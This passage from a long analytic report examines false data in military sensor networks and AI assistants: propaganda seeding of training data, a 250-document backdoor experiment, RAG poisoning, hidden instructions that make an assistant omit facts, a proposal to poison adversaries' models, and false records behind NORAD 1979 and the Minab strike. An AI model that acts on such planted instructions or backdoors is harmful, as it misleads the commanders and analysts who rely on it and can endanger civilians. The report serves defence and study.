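In the simulation, a vehicle on its own scored 64.1, so an undefended vehicle would have scored higher by ignoring data from the others. CP-uniGuard restored nearly all the benefit of collaboration, but the attack was crude because it caused large conflicts with what the vehicle could see. Zhang and colleagues did not test CP-uniGuard against their half-metre shifts, but they tested ROBOSAC, which also checks groups of members for agreement, and it detected almost nothing.

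Hu and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could keep each false report just within the permitted disagreement, and that several compromised members could place a consistent false object in the vehicle's blind spot. The second weakness is hard to remove because a vehicle collaborates to learn about objects it can't see. A vehicle whose own sensors fail may also reject honest members.

The checks are also slow. In the researchers' test, finding a member that sent false data in a group of five took about 1.7 seconds. A car at 50 km/h travels about 24 metres in that time.

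*All Vehicles Can Lie* (2026) proposes a defence for networks in which a vehicle can't assume that any vehicle is honest, itself included.

### From road junctions to military networks

None of these experiments used a military network, although the US Navy's and Air Force's research offices helped fund MATE, and Hallyburton and Pajic mention remote reconnaissance as a possible use. The simulation tools behind this work can also generate data from aerial cameras. Even the evidence on traffic is mostly artificial. *Multi-Agent Embodied Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed about 400 publications and found that evaluation still relies mainly on simulation, selected benchmarks and tests on stored data.

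The mathematics applies unchanged to military networks. A series of small steps can make a filter lose track of a warship just as it can a car, and three compromised sensors out of five control a median on land or at sea. The performance figures are much less transferable, partly because military sensors are often far apart. Four sensors around one junction see many of the same objects. But if ten drones each watch a random 5% of a sea area and one reports a boat, there is a 37% chance that at least one other drone can see the same spot and only a 7% chance that at least two can. With one other drone watching, the software can detect a contradiction but can't tell which report is false. Usually no other drone can see the spot, so the software has nothing to compare the report with.

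Reports may also arrive far more slowly. MATE can make 100 comparisons in ten seconds of traffic. If the members of a naval network report a contact once a minute, 100 comparisons take an hour and forty minutes, and the contact may have left by then.

Perhaps the most important difference is that military targets hide. A member that persistently reports a car nobody else can see at a junction is probably wrong, but a ship with a better sonar may be the only one to detect a submarine, and a trust system could lower its rating for a correct report. The effect would be especially severe under SABER's rule, because one disputed object can lower trust in everything else the ship reports. The software would need data on how well each sensor can detect each type of target, not just which area it covers. Armed forces may be reluctant to share this data, since an enemy who captured one member could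 use it to find gaps in detection.

Decoys cause the opposite error. If a metal copy of an aircraft fools four honest drones, their reports agree, so MATE raises trust in those drones and in the false track. It lowers trust in a fifth drone that correctly reports no aircraft.

A military adversary can also wait. Liu and colleagues' method looks for false data that persists from frame to frame, but a captured drone could report accurately for weeks and send false data only once, on the night of an attack. Its good record would then make the software more likely to trust the false report. A commander can limit the damage by requiring confirmation from a second, independent sensor before acting on any single member's report, however much trust the software assigns it. This rule can delay or prevent a response when only one uncompromised member can see a real threat.

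## Planted text and training data: deceiving the language-model layer

A language model that summarises reports for an operational picture relies on both the documents it receives with a request and the far larger collection of text it was trained on. An adversary can plant false text in both, sometimes just by publishing it on the web. The best-known attempt is the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites that publish millions of articles a year, apparently for very few human readers.

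### The Pravda network and Common Crawl

The French agency VIGINUM, which monitors foreign interference online, exposed the network in February 2024. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper on a new multilingual language model, reports that the network comprises more than 190 sites and produced over 3.6 million articles in 2024. The Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) and the Finnish company CheckFirst linked the sites to an IT company in Crimea (DFRLab, *Russia’s so-called “Pravda” network expands worldwide*, 2025).

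The sites mostly repost other people's material. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) lists Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers among the sources. In the German edition, 80% of the sources are Telegram channels, according to Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI*. The American Sunlight Project, which studies disinformation, found the pages so hard for people to use that it suspected machines were the real audience. It called the tactic "LLM grooming", meaning the mass production of false stories to influence large language models, as it recalls in American Sunlight Project's *How many LLM users are exposed to Russian propaganda?*

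DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) checked whether the articles had reached Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that many developers use as training text. The archive held 37 articles from the English-language Pravda site in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later. Each monthly release contains about two billion items, so even if a single release had held all 40,000 articles, they would have made up only 0.002% of it.

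The researchers then tested what Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large Meta model without chatbot training, had learned. They gave it the opening sentence of a known article and checked whether it wrote the rest.

| Material | Presence in Common Crawl | Did the model reproduce it? |
|---|---|---|
| English-language Pravda articles | About 40,000 by November 2025 | No meaningful test, because most are newer than the model's training text, which ends in December 2023 |
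| An article by the Russian state outlet RT on alleged US-Ukrainian biological laboratories | At least 17 copies in 2023 | Almost word for word |
| Reliable Russian News, part of Russia's Doppelgänger operation | Nearly 10,000 pages | No |
| Websites of Glassbridge, a network of Chinese PR firms | Pages without their article text, which the crawler could not load | No |
| A press release from the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN | Yes, number not given | Almost word for word |

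The audit therefore found Pravda's articles in an archive but did not show that any model had learned them. As the Doppelgänger result shows, thousands of archived pages may leave no trace that this test can find, because developers remove duplicates and low-quality pages before training. The RT article did reach the model, but a model that can complete an article from its first sentence will not necessarily repeat the article's claims when asked about laboratories in Ukraine.

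Other Russian plans target training data more explicitly. Lautman, in *Russia Is Trying to Groom AI Into Repeating Its Lies*, summarises a Bloomberg report on leaked documents from the Social Design Agency, a Russian organisation under Western sanctions. The documents describe reference websites built so that developers would scrape them into training data. They are evidence of intent, but they don't show that any model was affected.

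### What chatbots answer

In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that ten leading chatbots repeated the Pravda network's false claims in 33% of their answers. *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a study in Harvard's *Misinformation Review*, objects that NewsGuard did not publish all its questions and mixed answers that repeated a claim with answers that flagged it as disinformation.

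The Harvard study put 13 questions to four chatbots several times in April 2025. Of 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported the false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site, usually while calling the claim unverified or disputed. Nearly all the citations came in response to narrow questions about topics the mainstream press had not covered. The study therefore attributes the results to data voids, subjects on which a search finds little except propaganda, and found little evidence of grooming. But the two explanations are compatible, because a network that publishes millions of articles will fill many voids, and an adversary can create a void by inventing an event, which no honest reporter will have covered.

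GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) tested two language models on questions chosen because reliable coverage was missing. Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large each gave 128 answers about contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites, and both repeated the claim in about 70% of them. Of the answers that repeated the claim, Claude presented it as true in 28% and Mistral in 48%, or roughly 20% and 34% of all answers. Because of how the questions were chosen, these rates are weak evidence about ordinary use.

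The largest of these studies, *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026), from a NATO-accredited centre, analysed 18,263 answers from four AI search assistants about Latvia's 2026 parliamentary election. Sources owned or influenced by hostile states appeared in 34.6% of the answers in Russian, compared with 9.8% of those in English and 4.0% of those in Latvian. Openly Russian state media and institutions dominated these citations, while Pravda accounted for only 1%. The answers were generally factual, and the citations appeared most often on well-documented topics, a pattern that data voids cannot explain.

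This suggests that the language of a question to an intelligence assistant may matter more than Pravda's output. An analyst who asks about a Russian unit in Russian, perhaps to find local reports, could receive more state material than a colleague who asks in English. None of these studies shows that Pravda changed a model through training. The assistants could search the web, so a false answer may have come from a page they had just retrieved.

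### Three routes into a summary

| Route | What the adversary must control | When the effect starts | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning the training data | Enough documents that a developer will collect and keep | When a developer trains the next model, often months later | Until users replace the model or further training weakens the effect |
| Planting a document for retrieval | Text that the assistant's search will rank highly for the right question | As soon as the search index includes it | Until someone removes it or better documents outrank it |
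| Hiding an instruction in a document | One document that the assistant reads | At once | While the assistant is reading that document, or longer if it saves notes |

Poisoning training data would do little to help an adversary hide a ship movement next week. It is better suited to lasting aims, such as making a model unreliable in a future crisis.

### The 250-document experiment

During training, a model adjusts its weights to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. Poisoned documents can give it a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only after a trigger, such as a particular phrase. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested how many documents this takes. The UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute ran the study jointly.

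The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (adjustable weights). They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training text. Each document contained ordinary text, then the trigger (the word "SUDO" in angle brackets), then random gibberish. They wanted each model to write normally until the trigger appeared and then produce gibberish. They chose this effect because it is harmless and easy to measure.

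The measure was perplexity, which for a text of N tokens is

exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the i-th token. A model that hesitates evenly among 50 possible tokens at every step has a perplexity of 50. Souly and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

The attack failed with 100 documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text (420,000 of 260 billion tokens) and 0.0035% of the smallest model's. Although the share was about 20 times as large for the smallest model, the effect there was the weakest, according to the charts in Anthropic's own account. The number of documents thus mattered far more than their share of the training text.

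Smaller experiments gave similar results. In one, a backdoor made an existing model switch from English to German. In another, the researchers poisoned fine-tuning, the later and much smaller stage of training that shapes how a model responds to requests. The model then complied with harmful requests that contained the trigger, and increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

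Reports on the study often overstate its findings. DFRLab cites it as evidence that 250 documents can compromise a model's answers and that only full retraining can repair the damage. But Souly and colleagues did not test whether planted documents can give a model false beliefs, and the language-switching backdoor slowly weakened when they continued training on clean text. They also did not test models above 13 billion parameters, or whether a backdoor planted in the original training text survives the later training that turns a model into an assistant.

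A false belief is probably harder to plant than a trigger. Clean text almost never contains the trigger, so it doesn't teach the model a competing response, but a false claim that a port is closed competes with every true document about the port. This explanation is an inference from how training works, and the number of documents needed to shift such a belief is unknown.

An attacker must also get the documents into the training set. Anthropic considers this the main difficulty, since an attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of one page could just make that page longer. Wikipedia is one possible route. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of the Wikipedia text in training data, and DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found Pravda sites among Wikipedia's sources.

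If a backdoor gets into the model, ordinary testing is unlikely to find it. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁵ possible three-token triggers, far too many to try. A trigger that occurs naturally, such as the name of a ship, is easier to find by running realistic reports through the model, but the adversary can pick a name that will appear in reports only after a war has begun.

### Documents planted for retrieval

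Because a trained model knows nothing about last night's events, most assistants look up documents before answering, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Software converts the question and every stored passage into lists of numbers, q and d, and typically ranks the passages by

similarity = (q · d) / (|q| × |d|)

The value is close to 1 when the question and the passage are about the same thing. The assistant then receives the question and the few passages with the highest values. A planted passage must rank high enough to reach the assistant and then cause it to give the wrong answer.

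*PoisonedRAG* (2024) reports a 90% success rate with five planted texts per question in a database of millions. The size of the database gives little protection because the model receives only the top-ranked passages. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) argues that the attack works only when the planted texts outnumber the correct ones among those retrieved. If an assistant retrieves five passages and three are correct reports on the subject, two false ones would not be enough. In a data void, however, there may be no correct reports. The adversary also has to guess roughly what the analyst will ask, which is fairly easy if the adversary has just announced an attack that never happened.

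Something similar already happens on the open web. InternetUA's *Дослідження: ШІ відтворює російські фейки* (2026) summarises a study in which the think tank Demos examined 3,000 answers from five models. About one answer in six supported or amplified claims from a sanctioned Russian propaganda organisation, and another 31% used its claims without mentioning their origin. Demos uses the term "RAG poisoning" for placing false material on sites that look trustworthy.

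The weight a language model gives a document depends partly on features an adversary can imitate. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) found that a false claim attributed to an apparently credible source swayed models far more often than the user's own belief did. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a report's claimed origin changes its weight even when that origin is unverified, and that models adopt an error more readily when they already found it plausible. A forger who invents a likely ship movement and attributes it to a respected institute benefits from both effects.

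Instructions to the model can make it more vulnerable to false text. In *RAG-Stress*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) took questions that models had answered correctly without documents, then supplied a text in which they had changed one statement to support a wrong answer. The models switched to a wrong answer 10.9 to 13.5 percentage points more often, on average, when told to give priority to documents than when they could also rely on what they knew. An intelligence assistant can't easily avoid this problem, because it has to prefer new reports to old knowledge, so it needs some other way to check those reports.

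### Instructions hidden in a document

A language model receives its user's request and the documents to summarise as one stream of text. Developers train models to treat the two differently, but nothing enforces this distinction as strictly as a database enforces the one between commands and data. A sentence in a document that reads like an instruction may therefore change what the model does. Human readers may not notice the sentence if it is invisible on the page or in a part of the file they never open.

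Such an instruction can remove true information without adding a false claim. An assistant that follows an instruction to leave out a certain harbour produces a fluent summary with no sign of a gap. Maven's language-model tools analyse documents that users upload, so an officer could introduce the instruction by uploading a file that looks harmless.

Developers can strip invisible text, mark documents as untrusted and block an assistant that reads outside material from sending messages or changing tracks. A simple program outside the model can also list every input report and flag any that the summary does not cite, so that an analyst can read them. This check catches omissions but not sentences that misrepresent the reports they cite.

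### One claim on five websites

In the summer of 2026, Russia's defence ministry claimed that its forces had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye. According to GDI, the claim was false and no mainstream outlet had covered it. Mistral still answered "Yes", citing the ministry without a warning. Asked the same question eight times, it gave four kinds of answer, from full acceptance to a statement that there was no evidence. Claude reported that it had found only Russian state media accounts citing the ministry, and no independent confirmation.

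Claude's answer shows how an assistant should treat repeated claims. Suppose an analyst puts the probability that a village has fallen at 10%, and an independent report is four times as likely to appear if the village has fallen as if it hasn't.

| What the assistant has found | Factor by which the odds rise | Probability that the village has fallen |
|---|---|---|
| One report | 4 | 31% |
| Five independent reports | 4⁵ = 1,024 | 99% |
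| Five copies of one report | 4 | 31% |
| Any number of copies of a claim that the adversary would publish either way | 1 | 10% |

Counting copies of one article as independent reports is the same double counting that makes sensor networks' estimates overconfident, except that copying an article takes almost no effort. Language models seem vulnerable to it. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) tested 13 models with conflicting sources and found that they consistently favored some types of source over others, but that repeating a claim from a low-credibility source could reverse the preference.

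Summaries can add further copies of a false claim. *When Generated Information Returns* (2026) examined the reuse of model output as source material. More complete false claims survived, although the text endorsed them less openly. Cautious wording may protect a careful reader of a brief, but software or a clerk drops the word "reportedly" when turning "Russia reportedly holds Volnoye" into a coloured area on a map.

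### Filtering

Developers can remove known propaganda before training. TildeOpen's developers excluded websites under EU sanctions, including the Pravda network, and believed they were the first to filter training data for Russian state propaganda in this way. Such lists work only for sites that somebody has identified. They also miss the same claims on Telegram, Wikipedia or a newly registered site.

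A filter has to remove nearly all of the planted documents to prevent a backdoor. If an adversary plants 1,000 documents and the filter removes 70%, 300 remain, more than the 250 that were enough in the experiment. The filter would have to remove 90% to leave only 100, the number that failed to create a backdoor. This comparison assumes that the result holds for other models and triggers.

Filtering at retrieval is faster, because an operator can block a site in minutes. GDI gave Claude an exclusion list of 191 sites. Without the list, 30 of 34 matched answers involved those sites, and with it only one did. But the number of answers that agreed with the false claim was 10 in one condition and 13 in the other, and GDI cautions that the sample is too small to show a difference. Blocking also deprives analysts of useful evidence, such as an enemy ministry's statement, which shows what the enemy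 wants others to believe. A headquarters may do better to keep such sources and label them.

### Tracing copies to their source

*Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026) describes some recent designs that keep only one report from each group of copies. Software can group reports by shared wording, publication time and cited origin. Translation and paraphrase make copies harder to detect, and the software can also mistake reports from two independent witnesses for copies and discard one.

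Telling the model which reports share a source is easier but less precise. The same paper cites an experiment in which statements about sources also weakened the effect of documents that were not copies, by 0.04 to 0.12 in log-odds (the natural logarithm of the odds). At the upper end, that would reduce a probability of 31% to about 28%. This loss is small compared with the gap between 31% and 99% in the Volnoye example, so such statements are worthwhile if they stop the model from counting copies.

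A document's source label must come from the system that collected the document. If the model takes the label from the document itself, an adversary can write whatever label works best.

*RevPRAG* (2024) looks for signs of poisoning in the model's internal activity as the model writes an answer. An organisation would have to adapt and retest such a detector whenever it changed models, as the Pentagon did in 2026.

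### Links to the original

An analyst can follow a link to check a summary against the original report, but the link may be missing or the report may not support the summary. GDI found that Claude sometimes searched the web without producing citations, so the researchers had to infer the sources from the text. The Harvard study notes that chatbots often cite pages that contradict their answers. It also examined 30 answers that cited a Pravda site without using it to support the false claim. Only one explicitly identified the site as a source of disinformation, and about a third presented the site's claims as one side of "conflicting reports".

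A shared picture needs to show the whole chain of sources behind a report, not just a link to the last website. A useful record for Volnoye would trace the map symbol back through the summary and the news article to the ministry's statement, and show that the claim had no other source. An officer could then quickly see that five articles all repeat one claim by one side.

### Separating open from classified data

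In April 2024 Jennifer Swanson, then the US Army's software acquisition chief, argued that the military should train language models on verified data inside a secure network. She said that any commercial model that learns from the internet "is poisoned today" (Breaking Defense, *‘Poisoned’ data could wreck AIs in wartime, warns Army software acquisition chief*). She was more worried about the other algorithms soldiers would use to make battlefield decisions.

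A secure network makes retrieval poisoning much harder because outsiders cannot easily add documents to the database. It does not remove what commercial models, including the Mistral and Meta models that NATO's version of Maven can use, learned before they were installed on the network. Training a model only on military text would avoid this problem, but the armed forces have far less text than the web contains, so the model would probably be less capable.

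Insiders also remain a risk. The fine-tuning experiments suggest that a small, fixed number of bad examples can be enough to corrupt a model, and Souly and colleagues point out that adversaries could infiltrate the outside contractors who often supply fine-tuning data.

Complete separation would also deprive a headquarters of open sources, which are often the first to report an event. A workable compromise is to let open-source reports into the classified system, permanently marked with their origin, and to require other evidence before one of them changes a track. Summaries have to keep the mark, because otherwise a web article quoted in a secret brief can look like secret intelligence.

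### Has anyone poisoned a military system?

These sources contain no publicly documented case of a poisoned military system in service. *Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026), written for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, presents four representative cases, none of which involves a fielded military system: Microsoft's Tay chatbot, which users corrupted in 2016; manipulation of Wikipedia and the image collection LAION; the Pravda network; and a study in which researchers poisoned data on doses of the blood thinner warfarin.

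Swanson said in 2024 that she did not think the Army's data was poisoned. In July 2026 the analyst Mark Ginsberg wrote in Breaking Defense's *The AI disinformation gap the Pentagon may be missing* that it was unclear whether the Pentagon had already encountered the problem in its own systems. He called for provenance standards and for tests of whether hostile training data had influenced a model. The lack of public reports is weak evidence of safety, because a good backdoor stays hidden until its trigger appears and a government that found one might keep it secret.

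### The proposal to poison adversaries' models

In the Lieber Institute's *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025), Major Aaron Conti, a US Army lawyer expressing his own views, proposes that the United States itself covertly corrupt the training data of Chinese and Russian military AI. An enemy drone might then misidentify American vehicles. Conti thinks the surest method is a human source with access to a laboratory, a contractor or a data store, though this is also the hardest and riskiest.

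He would authorise this under Title 50 of the US Code, which governs covert action and requires a presidential finding and notification of Congress. In his view, the Pentagon's intelligence rules also leave room for such operations in peacetime, although they do not mention specific cyber techniques. He treats the law of armed conflict as a guide to planning before a war, when it is not formally binding.

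Conti raises several objections himself. China and Russia are developing defences, such as checks on training data and monitoring for unusual behaviour. They could retaliate, and the United States is particularly exposed because its armed forces use open, commercial and foreign data. An adversary might also keep using a damaged system, then blame the United States if the system kills civilians. Conti replies that planners can restrict triggers to clearly defined military situations and that protecting American troops justifies the remaining risk.

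Published experiments offer little support for that degree of control. The backdoors tested by Souly and colleagues made models produce gibberish, switch languages or comply with harmful requests, and at least one faded with further training. An American planner could rarely test a backdoor on the real Chinese or Russian model, or learn whether it had survived the next update. If the poison went into public data, American and allied models might learn from it too. Title 50 forbids covert action intended to influence American public opinion or media, so planting false text on the open web would need particularly careful legal review.

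The risk to civilians is harder to contain than Conti suggests. A model trained to classify American military vehicles as civilian may also make the reverse error and mark a civilian lorry as a target. The law of armed conflict allows armies to mislead the enemy but prohibits killing or capturing an enemy by feigning protected status. A backdoor that made the enemy's software classify armoured vehicles as ambulances would raise the question of whether it breaks that rule, which Conti does not discuss.

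## False records already inside the system: NORAD 1979, the US Army's 2025 memo and Minab 2026

A false record can do serious harm even when no enemy planted it. In November 1979, training data appeared on American warning displays as a Soviet missile attack, and officers identified the error within minutes. In February 2026, American missiles hit a school in Minab, Iran, that US intelligence still listed as part of a naval base, although satellite images had shown a playground there for years.

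### The attack on the screens, 9 November 1979

On the morning of 9 November 1979, displays at four American command centres showed many Soviet missiles heading for North America. One belonged to NORAD, the US-Canadian command that watches for air and missile attack, and another to Strategic Air Command, which controlled the nuclear bombers and land-based missiles. The other two were the Pentagon's main and alternate command centres. Senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater investigated the incident and reported to the Senate Armed Services Committee in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980).

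Data from a simulated attack had got into the NORAD computer that handled live warnings, and the computer sent the data to the other centres formatted as a real warning. The four displays agreed only because they all showed the output of that computer.

The duty officers therefore bypassed the computer and contacted the sensor sites. Infrared satellites detect the heat of a rocket soon after launch, and radars can pick up the missile later in its flight. Neither had detected an attack. The alert ended after about six minutes, but by then about ten fighters had taken off from bases in the United States and Canada. The aircraft from which a president would command a nuclear war had also taken off, though the president was not on board.

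Six minutes is about a fifth of the flight time of a land-based missile from the Soviet Union. A missile from a submarine near the coast might have arrived in ten minutes or less, leaving very little time to decide.

That the sensors detected no missiles was strong evidence against a real attack because the supposed attack was so large. Even if the satellites had detected only one missile in ten, the chance of missing all 200 would have been 0.9²⁰⁰, less than one in a billion, assuming the misses were independent. A broken satellite link would have hidden all 200 at once, so the officers also needed to know that the sensors were working.

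*NORAD's Missile Warning System: What Went Wrong?* (1981), a report by Congress's audit agency, the General Accounting Office, examined NORAD's computers. NORAD had been testing software on equipment connected to the live system, and it set up a separate test facility after the 1979 incident.

That did not prevent two more false alerts in June 1980. According to Alan Borning's *Computer System Reliability and Nuclear War* (1987), NORAD constantly tested its lines to the other centres by sending messages in the same format as attack warnings, with zeros for the number of missiles. A failed chip replaced some of the zeros with twos. Strategic Air Command called NORAD, which had no sign of an attack. NORAD then changed the test messages and added checks for transmission errors.

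A mark on each record can also keep training data apart from real data. Link 16, the radio data link that NATO forces use to exchange tracks, has an exercise field in its track messages. The mark helps only if every program that copies the track also copies this field.

### The Army's memo on NGC2

The 1979 alert ended quickly partly because the false data produced a dramatic display that officers knew how to check. Someone with access to a modern command system could make a much smaller change, such as moving a supply depot's recorded position by two kilometres. In September 2025 the US Army's chief technology officer, Gabriele Chiulli, warned that a new prototype had almost no means of detecting misuse by its own users.

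The prototype was an early version of Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), which is meant to give Army units one shared source of data. Anduril, an American weapons company, leads the team that built it, and Palantir and Microsoft are among its partners. Reuters and Breaking Defense published details of Chiulli's memo in October 2025. Chiulli wrote that any authorised user could reach all applications and data, regardless of clearance or need, and that the system did not log what users did. He also described outside software that the Army had not fully assessed. One application had 25 serious vulnerabilities, and three others each had more than 200 that still needed review. He concluded that the Army should treat the platform as "very high risk".

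Together, the two main faults create a risk of secret changes. Broad access lets a supply clerk, or someone who has stolen the clerk's password, open records that have nothing to do with supply. If an application also allows editing, that person can change a position or a label. Without a log, an investigator who later finds the error cannot tell who made the change, when they made it, what the record contained before, or which other records the same person altered. Every record the account could open is then suspect. But the published passages concern access to information and its misuse, and do not establish that all users could edit everything. Nobody has reported any altered data in the prototype.

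Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer, replied that the memo was part of a process for sorting and reducing vulnerabilities. Army officials told Breaking Defense that they had already mitigated the problems. Anduril called the criticism an outdated snapshot, and Palantir said that nobody had found vulnerabilities in its platform. Garciga's reply is reasonable, since a security review is meant to find such faults in an early prototype. But none of these statements included test results that outsiders could use to check the repairs.

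### Edit rights and logs

The usual protection starts with separate permissions to read, add, change and approve records. A drone operator may need to add detections but has no reason to change a building's recorded purpose. The system can require a second person to approve a change that could put a building on a target list.

A log should keep the old value, the new value, the time, the user and the reason for each change. The person who altered a record may try to alter the log as well, so many designs link its entries with hashes, the short numbers used to verify satellite images. For entry eᵢ, the software computes

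hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, eᵢ)

where H is the hash function and hᵢ₋₁ is the hash of the previous entry. Changing entry 500 changes its hash and every hash after it. An administrator with full control could recompute them all, so a separate organisation has to keep copies of recent hashes.

A log doesn't prevent false entries, and a large one is too long for anyone to read in full. Software can search it for unusual behaviour, such as a logistics account that edits 40 target records in one night. A single edit by someone whose job is to edit such records would probably go unnoticed. If investigators did discover it, they could use the log to find that person's other changes.

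### The school beside the naval base

None of these controls would have caught the problem at Minab, where the record became false when the site changed, without anyone altering it. The Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school stood on land that had once been part of a naval compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) reports that two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the building and its grounds on 28 February 2026, the first day of the war. The article draws on unnamed officials who took part in the Pentagon's internal investigation. The Pentagon has not published its findings, so most of what is known about the American decisions comes from such sources.

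There is other evidence that the missiles were American. *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*, a Reuters investigation published by the Business Standard, quotes the military analyst Joseph Dempsey, who identified the missile as a type of Tomahawk but did not rule out an unknown model. It also reports that neither Israel nor Iran was among the countries with similar missiles.

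Reported death tolls differ. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 teachers had died, while Amnesty International counted 156 dead, including 120 children, according to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*. ABC Color's *Minab sigue de duelo nueve meses después del ataque* (2026) gives a breakdown that also totals 156: 120 pupils, 26 staff, nine parents and a worker from a nearby clinic. The Los Angeles Times reports more than 150 dead, at least 123 of them children. Military Times reports at least 168 dead in total, so some accounts may have confused the number of children with the total.

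Even the time of the strike is uncertain. The provincial governor put it at about 10:45 a.m., but a father told reporters that he reached the school at about 11:20 and was waiting outside when the missile hit, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The school had called parents to collect their children because the bombing had begun.

The physical changes to the site are easier to establish because commercial satellites photographed them. Just Security, a journal of security law, lists several between 2013 and 2016.

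| When | What happened at the site or in US records |
|---|---|
| 2013 | Images show the school building and the base in one compound |
| 2013–2016 | A fence goes up, watchtowers disappear, and three public entrances open |
| 2018 | An image shows painted walls, a football pitch and play markings |
| 2019 | An American analyst records changes to the site in a separate tool |
| February 2026 | The Defense Intelligence Agency's target coding still describes the building as part of the base |

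The New York Times (2026) reported on 11 March that officers at US Central Command had used outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency to create the target coordinates. People briefed on the military investigation told the newspaper about this preliminary finding.

Old imagery alone does not explain the error. The images used for the target were seven years old, according to New York Times reporting cited in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. If that figure is right, they were taken in 2019, after the fence, the entrances and the play markings appeared, and could have contradicted the record unless they were too coarse to show these details. Newser, summarising a report that blames human error, says analysts allegedly missed subtle but important changes in the images. A newer photograph might not have helped an analyst who expected to see a base.

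### The note from 2019

Bloomberg reported in June 2026 that at least one analyst had noticed the changes and recorded them in a system not connected to the main target database, according to the Los Angeles Times. The Decoder adds that staff reviewed the building several times but nobody updated the database.

That database, the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), dates from the 1980s and depends heavily on manual entry. The Defense Intelligence Agency is replacing it with a more automated system called MARS, but the replacement is years behind schedule. In 2020, government auditors pointed to long-standing deficiencies, according to The Decoder. At least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to the official target database.

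It is unclear how strong the analyst's warning was. Most reports say the analyst remarked on changes to the site, but Senator Tim Kaine asked in a letter why the school remained on the list for years after American intelligence had warned that it should come off (Office of Senator Tim Kaine, 2026). The difference matters because a recommendation to remove the target requires someone to make a decision, whereas a note that a wall had appeared is a reason to look at the site again. Kaine also asked what formal procedures analysts have for reporting doubts about a target and what review follows, and requested answers by 14 August.

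Connecting the two systems would have made the note available, but probably not prominent. A target file may contain dozens of remarks, and an officer who has minutes to read it could miss one from seven years ago. A remark that disputes a building's purpose is useful only if it changes the record's status from "confirmed" to "disputed" until somebody resolves the dispute.

### A thousand targets in a day

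American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war. Diplomatic talks had collapsed shortly before, and planners had to assess and approve the targets within days, according to The New Indian Express, citing Bloomberg. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that the Maven Smart System cut much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to several minutes.

CNN reported in July that commanders had set aside alerts in the target-development platform that called for staff to reverify old information (Aydogan, 2026, *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran*). Two of CNN's sources gave "expediency" as the reason, according to the American television station KEYT. Much of the intelligence behind the opening strikes was more than ten years old. Analysts had updated fixed sites last, after mobile and more threatening targets.

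That order makes sense for finding missile launchers, which can move overnight. A building stays in place, but its use can change, so a target list may give its exact coordinates with a description that is ten years out of date.

Staff cuts removed another possible check. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reports that the Pentagon launched a civilian-harm strategy in 2022, which called for mapping the civilian presence before an attack, and that the Trump administration ended the programme in 2025. Central Command's civilian-harm team shrank from ten people to one. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that the team did not review the Minab site, partly because of the cuts and partly because commanders had chosen not to involve it in planning. The newspaper adds that a review was not mandatory and that it is unclear whether one would have raised doubts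 about the site.

### The dispute over AI

The officials who spoke to the Los Angeles Times said that some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag stale information or inconsistencies in a target's file. It is not clear why the staff expected this. A Palantir spokesperson replied that the company was not responsible for the quality of the data or for detecting faulty intelligence, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. People familiar with the contracts said that the government is mainly responsible for the quality of the data, but that users often develop expectations that differ from the contract.

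Military Times reports that former military officials told Semafor that humans, not AI, were to blame. The dolos article *27 Years Later, Still Bombing the Wrong Targets* plausibly suggests that the whole compound probably received one identification number in the target database while the building was still military, and that the school then inherited that number. On this view, AI may have helped the military rush to 1,000 targets, but the false classification was older than Maven.

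The opposing argument, in msukhareva's newsletter, is that humans could not prepare and check hundreds of simultaneous strikes without algorithms, and that stale records become more dangerous at that scale. The newsletter treats an AI misclassification based on old data as a plausible hypothesis. The scale of the attack makes it likely that software helped, but it does not show which program, if any, labelled the school.

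According to the Los Angeles Times, the site entered Maven with its wrong classification and later emerged as a recommended target for the first day. If so, the falsehood came from the database, and Maven may have made someone more likely to act on it. It is unclear from the published accounts whether a model gave the school a high priority or merely kept it on a list that people had supplied. The Pentagon could help resolve this by releasing Maven's records of its inputs, rankings and user actions.

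### What Washington has acknowledged

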